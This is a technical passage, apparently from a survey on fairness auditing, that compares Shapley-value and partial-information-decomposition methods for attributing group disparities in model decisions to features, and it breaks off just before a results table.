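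The two methods agree on amplification only when the disparity is measured in bits. If the auditor instead divides the 1-point gap in average scores, X₁ gets all the interventional credit, because both groups have the same average on X₂. Subtracting X₂ increases the mutual information between score and group by removing variation in ability that would otherwise obscure the group, but it leaves the average gap unchanged.

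### How the replacement changes the answer

As in the example of the employer with two tests, the interventional figures depend on the replacement for an absent feature. Dutta and colleagues use constants. Suppose the auditor instead draws the absent value from a random applicant, as the methods for dividing a gap in rates usually do. In the amplification case, with only X₁ real, the output is Z + U − U′, where U′ is the random applicant's ability:

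| Output | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if Z = 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Probability if Z = 1 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

Outputs of −1 and 2 reveal the group. The pattern is the same as for the hiring score Z + U₁ + U₂ in the section on job-related features, so again

v(X₁) = 1 − ¾ × 0.918 ≈ 0.311

With only X₂ real, the output is independent of the person's group, so v(X₂) is zero, and v(both) is still 1. The credits become

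X₁: ½ × 0.311 + ½ × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.66

X₂: ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.311) ≈ 0.34

In the masking case, Z ⊕ U′ is a fair coin toss for both groups, so every v is zero and both credits are zero. The auditor misses the masked disparity even with full access to the model. The twins' credits remain ½ and 0.

Random draws have this effect because the auditor mixes the outputs before measuring the disparity. If the auditor instead measures the disparity for each possible replacement value and then averages, the credits return to ¾ and ¼ for amplification and to ½ and −½ for masking. The order of these two steps matters for mutual information but not for a signed gap in average scores, so mutual-information figures are ambiguous if the audit report mentions only "random replacement".

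Constants also cause problems, because the credits can depend on how the model computes the same decisions. Dutta and colleagues suggest using the feature's average, but the average of a bit is ½, which is not a possible score. If the college computes the masking rule as (X₁ − X₂)², setting X₂ to ½ gives everyone an output of ¼, and both credits are zero. A decision tree that makes the same decisions would treat ½ as either a high or a low score, and the credits would be ½ and −½.

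### Applicants who could not exist

Impossible combinations of values, such as a "husband" who has never married, are harder to notice than an impossible single value, such as half a point on a yes-or-no score. In the amplification case, nobody can have a first score of 2 and a second score of 0, because a first score of 2 requires high ability. The outputs of −1 and 2 in the table above come only from such impossible applicants, yet they account for 0.25 of the 0.311 bits.

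To see how much this matters, suppose a second college admits applicants whose first score is higher than their second. It treats every real applicant exactly as the first college does. The credits for X₁ and X₂ still differ:

| College's rule | Constant replacement | Random replacement | Potential contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X₁ − X₂ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Ŷ = 1 if X₁ > X₂, otherwise 0 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

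The interventional credits differ only because the two rules treat impossible applicants differently. With a trained model, nobody chose how it treats such applicants. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third being the product of the first two. Changing one input alone almost always breaks that relationship, so the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike anything in its training data, which affects the credits.

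### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Researchers who use the Shapley value to explain single predictions have argued about the same problem since about 2019. Let f be the model and x the person whose prediction needs explaining. There are two main value functions:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version uses random replacement. The conditional version averages the model's output only over people who share the person's values on S, so it never evaluates the model on an impossible applicant. Kumar and colleagues point out that the main paper on SHAP defined its scores with the conditional version, but the paper's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, estimates the interventional one.

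In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version with an example much like the twins. In their example, the conditional version gives half of the total credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Their argument depends on the distinction between a person's real features and the numbers entered into the model. Income and savings may affect each other in the world, but entering a different income doesn't change the savings field. Because the model's inputs are the only causes of its output, the auditor needs no theory of how features arise. This is convincing as an account of what the model does, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the person's income really changed. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore reserves the word "causal" for methods that also follow the effects of one feature on another.

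Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that the conditional method could mislead a fairness analysis because it can give substantial credit to a feature that the model must not use and does not use. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

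The potential contribution has the same property. The lender in the first section approved applicants on income alone, with a disparity of 0.029 bits. If an auditor adds the protected attribute to the list of features, the attribute and income each get half of the 0.029 bits. Anyone who took these figures as a description of the lender's rule would wrongly conclude that the rule used race.

Sundararajan and Najmi also find that sparse data can give every feature equal conditional credit, whatever the model does. This happens when everyone in the records has a unique value on every feature, as with income to the cent, because any single feature then identifies a person and their decision. Potential contributions calculated directly from such records would also be equal, so an auditor has to group the values first, and the grouping affects the result.

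Conditional credit also depends on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the shares of all the features, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the amplification case, the potential contributions are ¾ for X₁ and ¼ for X₂. If the records contain X₁ twice, each of the three columns gets ⅓. Together, the two copies get ⅔ instead of ¾, and neither ranks above X₂. With interventional credit, a copy the model doesn't use gets nothing and leaves the other shares unchanged.

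Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the goal. They recommend interventional credit for explaining a particular model and conditional credit for learning about the world from the data, and they support each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by credit and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost certain in advance, because a feature's interventional credit in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to the average changes the score by exactly that amount.

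For the second, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional credit found more of the 40 genes than interventional credit did. But interventional credit did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

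The gene result implies that a developer's choice of training method can determine whether interventional credit for a disparity falls on one proxy or several. Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional credit to detect bias. It can reveal that a model still relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates after a developer has removed that feature, although they concede that a simple correlation analysis can do the same.

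Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the interventional version of Shapley values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate and lists the need to estimate how features depend on each other as a drawback of the conditional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents two camps. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for nearly everything, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management, because impossible inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large credits.

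### Impossibility results

Some limits apply whichever version an auditor chooses. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the credits for a prediction add up to its difference from the average prediction over a chosen set of baseline cases.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit that it would get from its own function alone.

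SHAP meets both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, knowing only a feature's credit is no reliable improvement over guessing how the model responds to changes in that feature near a given person's value.

In the simplest case, a model f with one feature, the feature's credit is f(x) minus the average of f. Changing f far from x changes the average, so the credit can take any value while the model's behaviour near x stays the same.

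The theorem concerns individual predictions and does not directly cover group gaps or mutual information, but a similar problem arises for them. Suppose everyone in group A has an income of 3 and a score of 1, and everyone in group B has an income of 1 and a score of 0. If income is the only feature, it gets the whole gap of 1. But the score might rise, fall or stay flat just above an income of 1, so the credit does not show whether earning slightly more would help a member of group B. A credit of zero is no more reliable, because with random replacement both features in the masking case get zero, as they would if the college ignored them.

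Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of eight datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature to get a higher score and at telling whether the model was sensitive to a feature at all. On simple tabular data, cruder methods such as taking the model's gradient could do better. On images, no method they tried did much better than guessing.

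The theorem does not apply to linear models, and for other models they recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. An auditor of group disparity has already done much of this work, because each value v(S) comes from such an experiment. In the masking case, v(X₁) = 1 means that the decision reveals the group completely once the score is constant. The credits of ½ and −½ are averages over several experiments, so a reader cannot recover that fact from them. When there are only a few features, an auditor should publish the whole table of values along with the credits.

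*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a different objection, that the Shapley value can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. It proves this for some yes-or-no functions, counting a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that explains the prediction. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues cite related work by Marques-Silva and Huang as a reason to consider alternatives to the Shapley value, which is partly why they take a vote among five rules for dividing credit. The vote can't correct for a badly chosen value function, though, because all five rules use the same one.

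Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of correlated features cannot simultaneously match the credits in every trained model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and rank every pair of features. Their computer-checked proof needs only two models that rank the same pair of features in opposite orders. The colleges that use different twin scores have such models. X₁ ranks first at one college and X₂ at the other, so no single ranking can match both.

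In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed feature rankings that changed between training runs. The same study also shows that, in a fairness audit, if a proxy and an innocuous feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, which of them ranks higher is close to a coin toss that depends on the random seed used in training. This is a serious problem for claims about a type of model or a training procedure, but much less serious for an audit of one model already in use, because two auditors who apply the same method to that model should get the same ranking.

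Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where features remain indistinguishable. For the twins, averaging (½, 0) and (0, ½) gives (¼, ¼), which equals the potential contribution. The match depends on the twins being exact copies, and models trained on features that are only similar will usually make somewhat different decisions.

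They also prove that conditional credit has the same instability when two correlated features have equal effects and symmetrical causal positions. It is less clear how different the effects must be for the ranking to become stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the order reversed in 48% of comparisons between models in one of their experiments and in none in another. They tested the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which they acknowledge is only a rough approximation of the conditional credit in their theorem.

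Another limit comes from relying on records alone. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications on whether models reason in the same way about different groups. They argue that this is a question about interventions, so observational data cannot answer it without causal assumptions. The three colleges with twin scores are an example, since no amount of admissions data would show which score each college uses.

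### Which question each answer fits

The choice of method should follow from what the auditor wants to know:

| Question | Suitable calculation |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model respond to? | Interventional credit, with a stated replacement |
| Do equal approval rates hide different treatment? | Interventional values, measured separately for each realistic constant |
| Which recorded features carry the group information in the decisions? | Potential contribution |
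| Which features would rank highest in other models trained the same way? | Interventional credit averaged over many retrained models, with ties |

A regulator who suspects that a lender uses postcodes is asking the first question, and the potential contribution could wrongly implicate a lender that ignores them. The third question is more useful to a college deciding which scores to collect next year, because interventional credit would make the unused twin look harmless.

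An auditor who has both the model and the records can calculate both kinds of credit and look for features where the two differ. If a feature has a sizeable potential contribution but no interventional credit, the model probably ignores it, but a retrained model could use it in place of another proxy. If a feature has interventional credit but no potential contribution, the model responds to it in a way that may not show in the overall rates, and the auditor should compare decisions within each level of that feature.

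## Whether the information decomposition is well defined and can be estimated

Potential contributions depend on redundant information, which Shannon's theory does not determine. For two sources, the theory gives only three equations for the four parts. For three sources, Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, counts 18 parts and only seven equations. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, review 19 definitions proposed since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best.

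### Rival definitions of redundant information

The standard test case is the two-bit copy. Suppose one file lists each person's sex and another lists their ethnic group, the two are independent and evenly split, and the target Z is the pair. Williams and Beer's original measure finds how much each source reveals about each value of Z, and averages the smaller amount:

Red(Z:(X₁,X₂)) = Σ P(z) min[ I(X₁;z), I(X₂;z) ]

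Learning either someone's sex or their ethnic group raises the probability of their true combination of the two from ¼ to ½, which is one bit of information. The smaller of the two amounts is therefore always one bit, and under the measure there is one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and no unique information. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, there is no redundant information and each file has one unique bit.

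Harder, Salge and Polani objected in 2013 that Williams and Beer's measure does not distinguish sources that carry the same information from sources that only carry the same amount. They proposed the identity property, which says that when the target is a copy of two sources, the redundant information should equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here. But zero is not the only defensible answer. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a shared-exclusion measure that counts what two observers both know. If one sees that a person is a woman and the other sees that she belongs to ethnic group 1, both know that at least one of those descriptions is true. This rules out one of the four combinations of gender and ethnic group, which gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

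Two other definitions are stricter. Kolchinsky (2022), in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, looks for the most informative signal that someone could imitate from either source alone. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, count only common knowledge, meaning distinctions that both observers can make with certainty.

The choice affects audits. Take the employer who approves applicants who pass both tests, with a disparity of 0.064 bits:

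| Definition | Redundant with the decision: first test alone | Second test alone | First test's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.029 | 64% |
| Williams and Beer | 0.064 | 0.029 | 77% |
| Shared exclusion | 0.069 | 0.045 | 68% |
| Kolchinsky | 0.036 | 0.029 | 55% |
| Gottwald and Braun | 0 | 0 | 50% |

All five definitions give 0.064 bits for the two tests together, because the tests determine the decision. The definitions differ only in how they divide this total, but by enough that the first test can look either dominant or no more important than the second.

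Some of these definitions suit attribution badly. The second test carries only 0.029 bits about the group, so a redundancy of 0.045 bits makes its unique information negative. Adding the second test to the first also lowers the shared-exclusion redundancy from 0.069 to 0.064 bits, so the proof that potential contributions are never negative no longer works. The common-knowledge definition would give income no credit for the decisions of the lender that approved 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners, because nobody could infer the decision from income with certainty, even though the lender used only income.

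Liardi and colleagues find that Bertschinger and colleagues' definition satisfies 16 of the properties they list, more than any other measure. They also report criticisms of it, including that it can introduce artificial correlation between the sources. This matters in practice, because the definition attributed the whole disparity to income for a lender that treated equally rich applicants differently. It is a reasonable default, but an auditor should report which definition they used alongside the scores.

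### Theorems about three or more sources

No definition can satisfy everyone, because some of the properties people want are incompatible. In 2014 Rauh and colleagues proved that no measure for three or more sources can have both the identity property and non-negative parts. Matthias and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if the identity property is weakened to require only that independent sources have no redundant information about a copy of themselves. They also state an implicit assumption of the original proof, that relabelling a variable's values does not change the decomposition (re-encoding invariance).

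The proof uses two independent fair bits, S₁ and S₂, and a third source S₃ = S₁ ⊕ S₂. The target is all three together. Any two sources determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of any pair, and no pair may have redundant information. But each source carries one bit about the target, and the target contains only two bits. Three separate bits do not fit into two, so some pair must overlap unless a part is negative. ∎

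Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, use the same example to show that the parts can add up to three bits when the total is two. They also prove that no fixed choice of parts to leave out corrects the sum in every system. They construct a second system from three independent copies of the example. Each source holds one bit from each copy, and the target takes one bit from each copy, each time from a different source. The parts have the same values as before, but the total is now three bits, so no single rule for adding them can give the correct total in both systems.

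Besides the weak identity property, Lyu and colleagues assume Williams and Beer's basic axioms and that a system's decomposition agrees with those of its subsystems. One of their lemmas also tacitly requires the parts to be non-negative, as Liardi and colleagues point out. If one part can be −1 bit, the parts in the first example add up again. Kolchinsky instead drops the usual rule for adding up the parts, but Matthias and colleagues reply that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information.

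The theorems don't directly affect potential contributions, because each calculation has just two sources, the decision Ŷ and a bundle of features X_S. For two sources, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure has the identity property, non-negative parts and re-encoding invariance. The theorems do limit how finely an auditor can divide the credit, because separating what the decision shares with income only, with postcode only and with both would require three sources. The Shapley value gives income and postcode one share each but doesn't identify those three parts.

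Gutknecht's theorem matters more in practice because it concerns conditioning. An auditor who already knows one source, such as an applicant's region, can decompose what the other sources add in two ways. One is to remove everything that region provides from the original decomposition and regroup the rest. The other is to recompute the decomposition within each region and average the results. The source chain rule requires the two methods to agree. This holds automatically with two sources, but Gutknecht proves that with three or more, no measure with non-negative parts can always satisfy the rule.

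The counterexample translates easily into an audit. An employer recruits in two equally large regions, each with the same mix of two equally large groups:

| | Approved | Holds a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | Group B only | Nobody |
| Region 2 | Everybody | Group B only |

Within each region, either the decision or the certificate is constant, so they share no information about the group. In the pooled records, each carries 0.311 bits about the group and together they carry 0.5. If no part is negative, at least 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.5 ≈ 0.123 bits must be redundant, and adding region to both sources cannot reduce what they share. The source chain rule requires that amount to be zero. ∎

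When the certificate is the only feature, its potential contribution is 0.123 bits in the pooled records, or 39% of the disparity, but zero within each region. The within-region figure is more useful here because nobody holds the certificate in the region where the employer discriminates. In general, an auditor cannot get the pooled contribution by adding or averaging the contributions within regions or job grades.

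### A theorem that applies to two sources

Mutual information obeys a chain rule when a protected attribute has several components. For example, the disparity by sex and ethnic group together equals the disparity by sex plus the disparity by ethnic group among people of the same sex. Matthias and colleagues prove that redundant information cannot obey such a rule, even with only two sources, if the parts of the decomposition are non-negative and re-encoding invariance holds.

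The proof uses only weak versions of those two conditions. One is that swapping the components of the target changes nothing. The other is that a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. Liardi and colleagues independently proved the closely related result that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's basic axioms.

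To see the idea of the proof, suppose an employer approves all women and no men. Sex and ethnic group are independent and evenly split. A feature X equals 1 for women of ethnic group 1 and men of ethnic group 2, and 0 for everyone else. The disparity is one bit. The redundant information between X and the decision depends on which component comes first:

| Order | First component | Second component | Total |
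|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, then ethnic group | 0: X is independent of sex | 0: the decision is constant within each sex | 0 |
| Ethnic group, then sex | 0: X and the decision are each independent of ethnic group | 1: within an ethnic group, each reveals sex | 1 |

An auditor who starts with sex attributes none of the disparity to X, while one who starts with ethnic group attributes all of it to X. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure is zero for the pair as a whole, so it violates the chain rule, as any measure with the other two properties must.

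This theorem applies to feature attribution only when the attribute can be split into components. It does not affect a comparison of two groups, because a variable with two values has no informative components to separate. An intersectional audit should calculate contributions for the combined attribute directly rather than add up contributions for sex and ethnic group.

### Calculating unique information

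Computing Bertschinger and colleagues' unique information requires a minimisation. With g groups, a yes-or-no decision and k combinations of feature values, the minimisation has g(k − 1) free variables. Four groups and 1,024 combinations give 4,092 variables, which is manageable for a convex problem.

For two groups there is a shortcut that needs no search. It follows from the account of union information, the information available from at least one source, that Mages and Rohner (2023) give in *Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions*:

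1. Rank the feature's values by how much more common they are in group A than in group B. Add up the two groups' shares in that order to draw a curve, with B's share on the horizontal axis and A's on the vertical. This is the ROC curve for guessing the group from the feature.
2. Draw the same curve for the decision. It has one corner, at the two groups' approval rates.
3. Stretch a single curve over both, without dents. The mutual information between the group and a signal with this curve is the union information.
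4. Subtract the union information from I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;X) to get the redundant information.

For the employer's first test, the combined curve has one corner at (0.20, 0.48) from the decision and another at (0.50, 0.80) from the test. The union information is 0.0910 bits, so the redundant information is 0.0644 + 0.0731 − 0.0910 = 0.0465 bits.

The curves also show when a disparity has an unexplained remainder, which is zero exactly when the decision's corner lies on or below the features' curve. For a reviewer who approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, this means that someone could use the features to pick out 60% of group A while wrongly including no more than 40% of group B, and fairly weak proxies are enough for that.

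With more than two groups, the curves no longer give Bertschinger and colleagues' measure. Mages and Rohner compare each group with all the others, which gives a different measure. An auditor who wants the original has to run the minimisation.

### Errors in small samples

Liardi and colleagues say that Bertschinger and colleagues' measure is continuous, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause small errors in the parts of the decomposition. It is less clear how much data is needed, and Liardi and colleagues leave systematic tests on real data to future work. Dutta and colleagues' admissions simulation was a very easy case because it had 10,000 applicants and only eight possible combinations of feature values.

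Sampling noise alone makes variables look related, so estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. A standard approximation, which George Miller published in 1955, puts the average excess at

(g − 1)(k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

for g groups, k categories and N people. For the lender with 200 applicants, the excess in I(Z;Ŷ) is about 0.004 bits, or an eighth of the 0.029-bit disparity. Random variation matters more at that size. The 95% margin on the 20-point gap is about 14 points either way, which corresponds to anything from 0.003 to 0.083 bits. With 20,000 applicants the range narrows to about 0.025 to 0.033.

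The features cause more estimation bias than the decision does, because five features with four bands each have 1,024 combinations. With 10,000 applicants and two groups, the estimate of I(Z;X) is too high by about 0.074 bits, more than twice the lender's whole disparity. Reducing this bias to a tenth of the disparity would take about 250,000 applicants.

This error makes the features appear to explain too much. Suppose those 1,024 combinations are equally common and unrelated to the group, and a reviewer approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The whole disparity is then unexplained. But each combination has only about ten applicants, and by chance one group usually outnumbers the other. Guessing the larger group in each combination would be right for about 63% of the applicants in the file. That is better than the 60% from guessing by the reviewer's decision, so the estimated remainder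 is zero, and the estimate attributes the whole disparity to features that have nothing to do with it.

An auditor can avoid this mistake by splitting the records, using one half to learn which combinations suggest which group and the other half to calculate the decomposition. In this example, the guesses would be right only half the time on the new records, and the unexplained disparity would reappear. As another check, the auditor can shuffle the group labels and repeat the whole calculation, because any contributions that remain are due to noise.

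### Continuous and numerous features

Continuous features such as income usually have to be divided into bands before the decomposition can be estimated. Wide bands discard group information, which can make the unexplained remainder too large. If a lender's cutoff is $60,000 and the lowest band covers everyone under $100,000, income will seem to explain little. Narrow bands each contain few people and make the remainder too small. An auditor should try several widths and report how much the shares change.

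Formulas for normally distributed variables don't require dividing values into bands. Liardi and colleagues note that several rival measures, including Williams and Beer's and Bertschinger and colleagues', agree when two sources and a single target are jointly normal. The redundant information is then the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. But race and sex are categories and most decisions are yes or no, so the formula rarely fits an audit. For the employer's first test, it would give 0.064 bits of redundant information instead of 0.047.

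A trained classifier is more promising. The auditor trains a model, such as a neural network, to predict the group from the features, then uses its predicted probability as a single feature in place of all of them. If the probabilities are exact, this loses no information about the group. If the classifier is poor, the features get too little credit. On new records, H(Z) minus the classifier's average log loss in bits is, on average, no higher than the true I(Z;X), so this error is downward, whereas the error from small samples is upward. An auditor who reports an unexplained remainder should therefore show that a better classifier would not remove it.

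The classifier handles the large number of combinations of feature values, but the Shapley value still requires a separate model for each subset of features, because a classifier trained on income and postcode together does not show what income reveals alone. Ten features require 1,023 models. With twenty features, sampling 100 feature orders limits this to at most 2,000 models but adds further sampling error to each feature's share.

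## Whether acting on the scores reduces the disparity

A lender that learns how much each feature contributes to a gap will usually want to shrink the gap, and the obvious step is to change how it uses the feature with the highest score. It can do this in three ways:

- Blank the feature, by giving the existing model the same value for everyone.
- Drop the feature and retrain the model on the others.
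- Keep every feature, but add a penalty for disparity when training the model.

### One score, three actions

The score from the section on causal paths is 2·income + 2·savings. Average income is one unit higher in group A, and savings are half of income plus an amount unrelated to income or group. Suppose this score predicts the true outcome perfectly, income has a variance of 1, and the unrelated amount has a variance of ¼. The gap in average scores is 3, and interventional attribution assigns 2 of it to income and 1 to savings.

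| Action | Resulting score | Gap | Variance in outcomes explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2·income + 2·savings | 3 | 100% |
| Blank income | 2·savings | 1 | 60% |
| Blank savings | 2·income | 2 | 80% |
| Drop income and retrain | 4·savings | 2 | 80% |
| Drop savings and retrain | 3·income | 3 | 90% |
| Retrain with the gap limited to 2 | income + 2·savings | 2 | 90% |
| Retrain with no gap allowed | 2·savings − income | 0 | 10% |

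Blanking a feature removes exactly the amount of the gap credited to it. Retraining without the feature removes less, because the model then relies more on the remaining feature. Retraining without savings doesn't reduce the gap at all, although savings had a third of the credit. Duplicate features are the extreme case, since a model retrained without one can use the other.

Limiting the gap to 2 works better than dropping income, because it halves income's weight and keeps the information in savings. But eliminating the gap requires a negative weight on income, which few lenders would want to defend because the richer of two applicants with equal savings would get the lower score.

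Even for blanking, the score is a reliable guide only because this model is linear. The employer in the earlier example approves applicants who pass two tests, with a gap of 28 points. If an absent test counts as a pass, the second test has a Shapley share of 9 points, but the gap rises to 30 points if the employer stops using that test. The Shapley value averages the test's effect when added first (20 points) and when added last (−2 points), and only the second figure describes removing it from the current model. An auditor who plans to blank one feature should therefore use v(all) − v(all except that feature), which can be calculated from the values already computed for the Shapley shares.

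### Dropping features from real models

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) tries both blanking and retraining on the same credit model. A statistical test for unequal approval rates initially gave a p-value of 0.022, which is evidence of a disparity. Dropping the telephone variable and retraining raised the p-value to 0.10. It barely changed the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks applicants (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking) and fell from 0.839 to 0.838. Setting everyone's credit duration to 24 months without retraining raised the p-value to 0.21, but the AUC fell to 0.738. A higher p-value means only that chance has become a more plausible explanation for the gap, which may not have shrunk.

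A larger and more recent experiment had less encouraging results. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) trained four models on 446,902 mortgage applications filed in New York State in 2017, then dropped one feature at a time and retrained. It measured whether prediction errors fell more heavily on one racial group, not whether approval rates differed. The disparity remained statistically significant after every removal it reports.

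They conclude that dropping loan purpose improves fairness the most, because it raises their fairness score in all four models. Their own figures suggest the opposite. The score depends on the sizes of the groups, and the smaller group here was only 9.4% of applicants. By their formulas, a model whose errors were unrelated to race would score about 0.594, not 1. All four models scored above that, and dropping loan purpose moved them further away. The statistic that corrects for group size, where lower is better, also got worse:

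| Model | Fairness score: all features | Without loan purpose | Corrected statistic: all features | Without loan purpose | Without minority share of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.663 | 0.690 | 79 | 137 | 64 |
| Random forest | 0.671 | 0.754 | 19 | 41 | 13 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.657 | 0.670 | 73 | 94 | 68 |
| Neural network | 0.656 | 0.673 | 70 | 90 | 72 |

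Atif and Giudici had found the same problem in a simulation, where adding noise to the minority's predictions raised every model's fairness score. Dropping loan purpose also cut the logistic regression's already low AUC of 0.679 by 0.076. A lender that followed the uncorrected score would have lost predictive performance and made the disparity worse. Dropping the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, an obvious proxy for race, modestly reduced the disparity in three of the four models.

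Older studies were also discouraging. *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) found that removing race proxies that were important to its models' predictions improved neither fairness nor accuracy. On the COMPAS data, *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) found that the number of prior offences was unusually important for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. Retraining without that feature moderately reduced the disparity but noticeably hurt performance. Training a separate model for the subgroup worked better, cutting the subgroup's false positive rate by 7.5% and raising its accuracy by 7%, but a court would have to use defendants' race and sex to choose the model.

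### The discrimination coefficient

Retraining once per feature is expensive, and it only becomes possible once someone has chosen a type of model. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues try to predict from the data alone which features a developer should remove. Their discrimination coefficient for a set of features S is a product of three terms:

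v(S) = Red(Y:(X_S,Z)) × I(Z;X_S) × I(Z;X_S|Y)

The first term is the information about the true outcome Y that the features share with the protected attribute, using Bertschinger and colleagues' definition of redundant information. The second measures how strongly the features act as proxies for the protected attribute, and the third measures this among people with the same outcome. The product is zero if the features are unrelated to the outcome, unrelated to the protected attribute, or unrelated to the protected attribute once the outcome is known. Adding a feature to the set cannot lower any of the three terms, so it cannot lower their product, and every feature's Shapley share is therefore at least zero.

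Khodadadian and colleagues calculated the shares for 5,334 COMPAS records, covering 3,247 African American and 2,087 White defendants. The outcome was arrest within two years of release. They also gave each feature an accuracy coefficient, the Shapley share of the information about the outcome that would be lost without it:

| Feature | Discrimination (×10⁻⁶) | Accuracy (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.09 | 1.79 |
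| Prior counts | 5.05 | 3.61 |
| Length of stay in jail | 2.31 | 1.83 |
| Gender | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 1.39 | 0.17 |

They then trained a neural network with all five features, and again with each feature removed in turn. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' predictions, which is zero when the predictions have the same distribution. Removing age or prior counts lowered the bias most, as expected from the coefficients. In a simulation with five features, removing the one with the highest coefficient also gave the lowest average bias over 100 runs.

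The COMPAS result is encouraging but weak evidence. Choosing two of the five features at random would pick the right pair one time in ten. Age and prior counts are also strong predictors of the outcome, and removing any strong predictor tends to make a model's predictions more alike for everyone. The simulation was an easier case because its most discriminatory feature was also the least useful for prediction.

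The shares add up to v for all five features, about 16.5 × 10⁻⁶. This total is a product of three amounts of information, not the disparity itself, so doubling all three would increase it eightfold. Age has 37% of the total, but this does not mean that age causes 37% of the gap or that removing age would close 37% of it.

The coefficient can be zero for a feature that produces the entire gap. The lender in the first section that approved exactly the applicants who would repay had a gap of 30 points. A feature that identified those applicants would carry no information about the group among people with the same outcome, so the third term, and therefore the whole coefficient, would be zero. That result might be reasonable for someone who trusts the recorded outcomes, but it is a poor guide to reducing the demographic parity gap.

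To choose features, Khodadadian and colleagues combine the two columns into a single score, accuracy − α × discrimination, where the developer picks α. On the COMPAS figures, charge degree has the lowest score for any α below about 3,440, so it would be removed first, even though it has the lowest discrimination coefficient of the five. Above that, age has the lowest score. The choice of α therefore affects which feature is removed at least as much as the attribution does.

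### Training with a penalty on non-exempt disparity

Dutta and colleagues leave all the features in the model and penalise only the disparity that the critical features X_c cannot account for. They train a neural network to minimise

prediction error + λ × penalty

where a larger λ gives fairness more weight. Unique information is hard to compute at every training step, so they approximate it from correlations. If ρ is the correlation between two variables, their mutual information is roughly −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is exact for jointly normal variables. Writing Ĩ for this approximation, the penalty for unique information is

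Ĩ(Z;Ŷ) − min{ Ĩ(Z;Ŷ), Ĩ(Z;X_c) }

This penalty is zero whenever the decision is no more strongly correlated with the group than the critical feature is. An employer whose coding test has a correlation of 0.3 with the group could therefore switch to hiring by postcode without penalty, as long as the correlation between its decisions and the group was at most 0.3. Two other penalties approximate I(Z;Ŷ|X_c) and I(Z;Ŷ|X_c,X′), where X′ is another feature that the developer suspects of masking the disparity.

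They compared these three penalties with one for demographic parity and one for equalized odds, on four simulated systems that decide who sees a job advertisement. The table shows how each penalty affected accuracy and the true non-exempt disparity M*:

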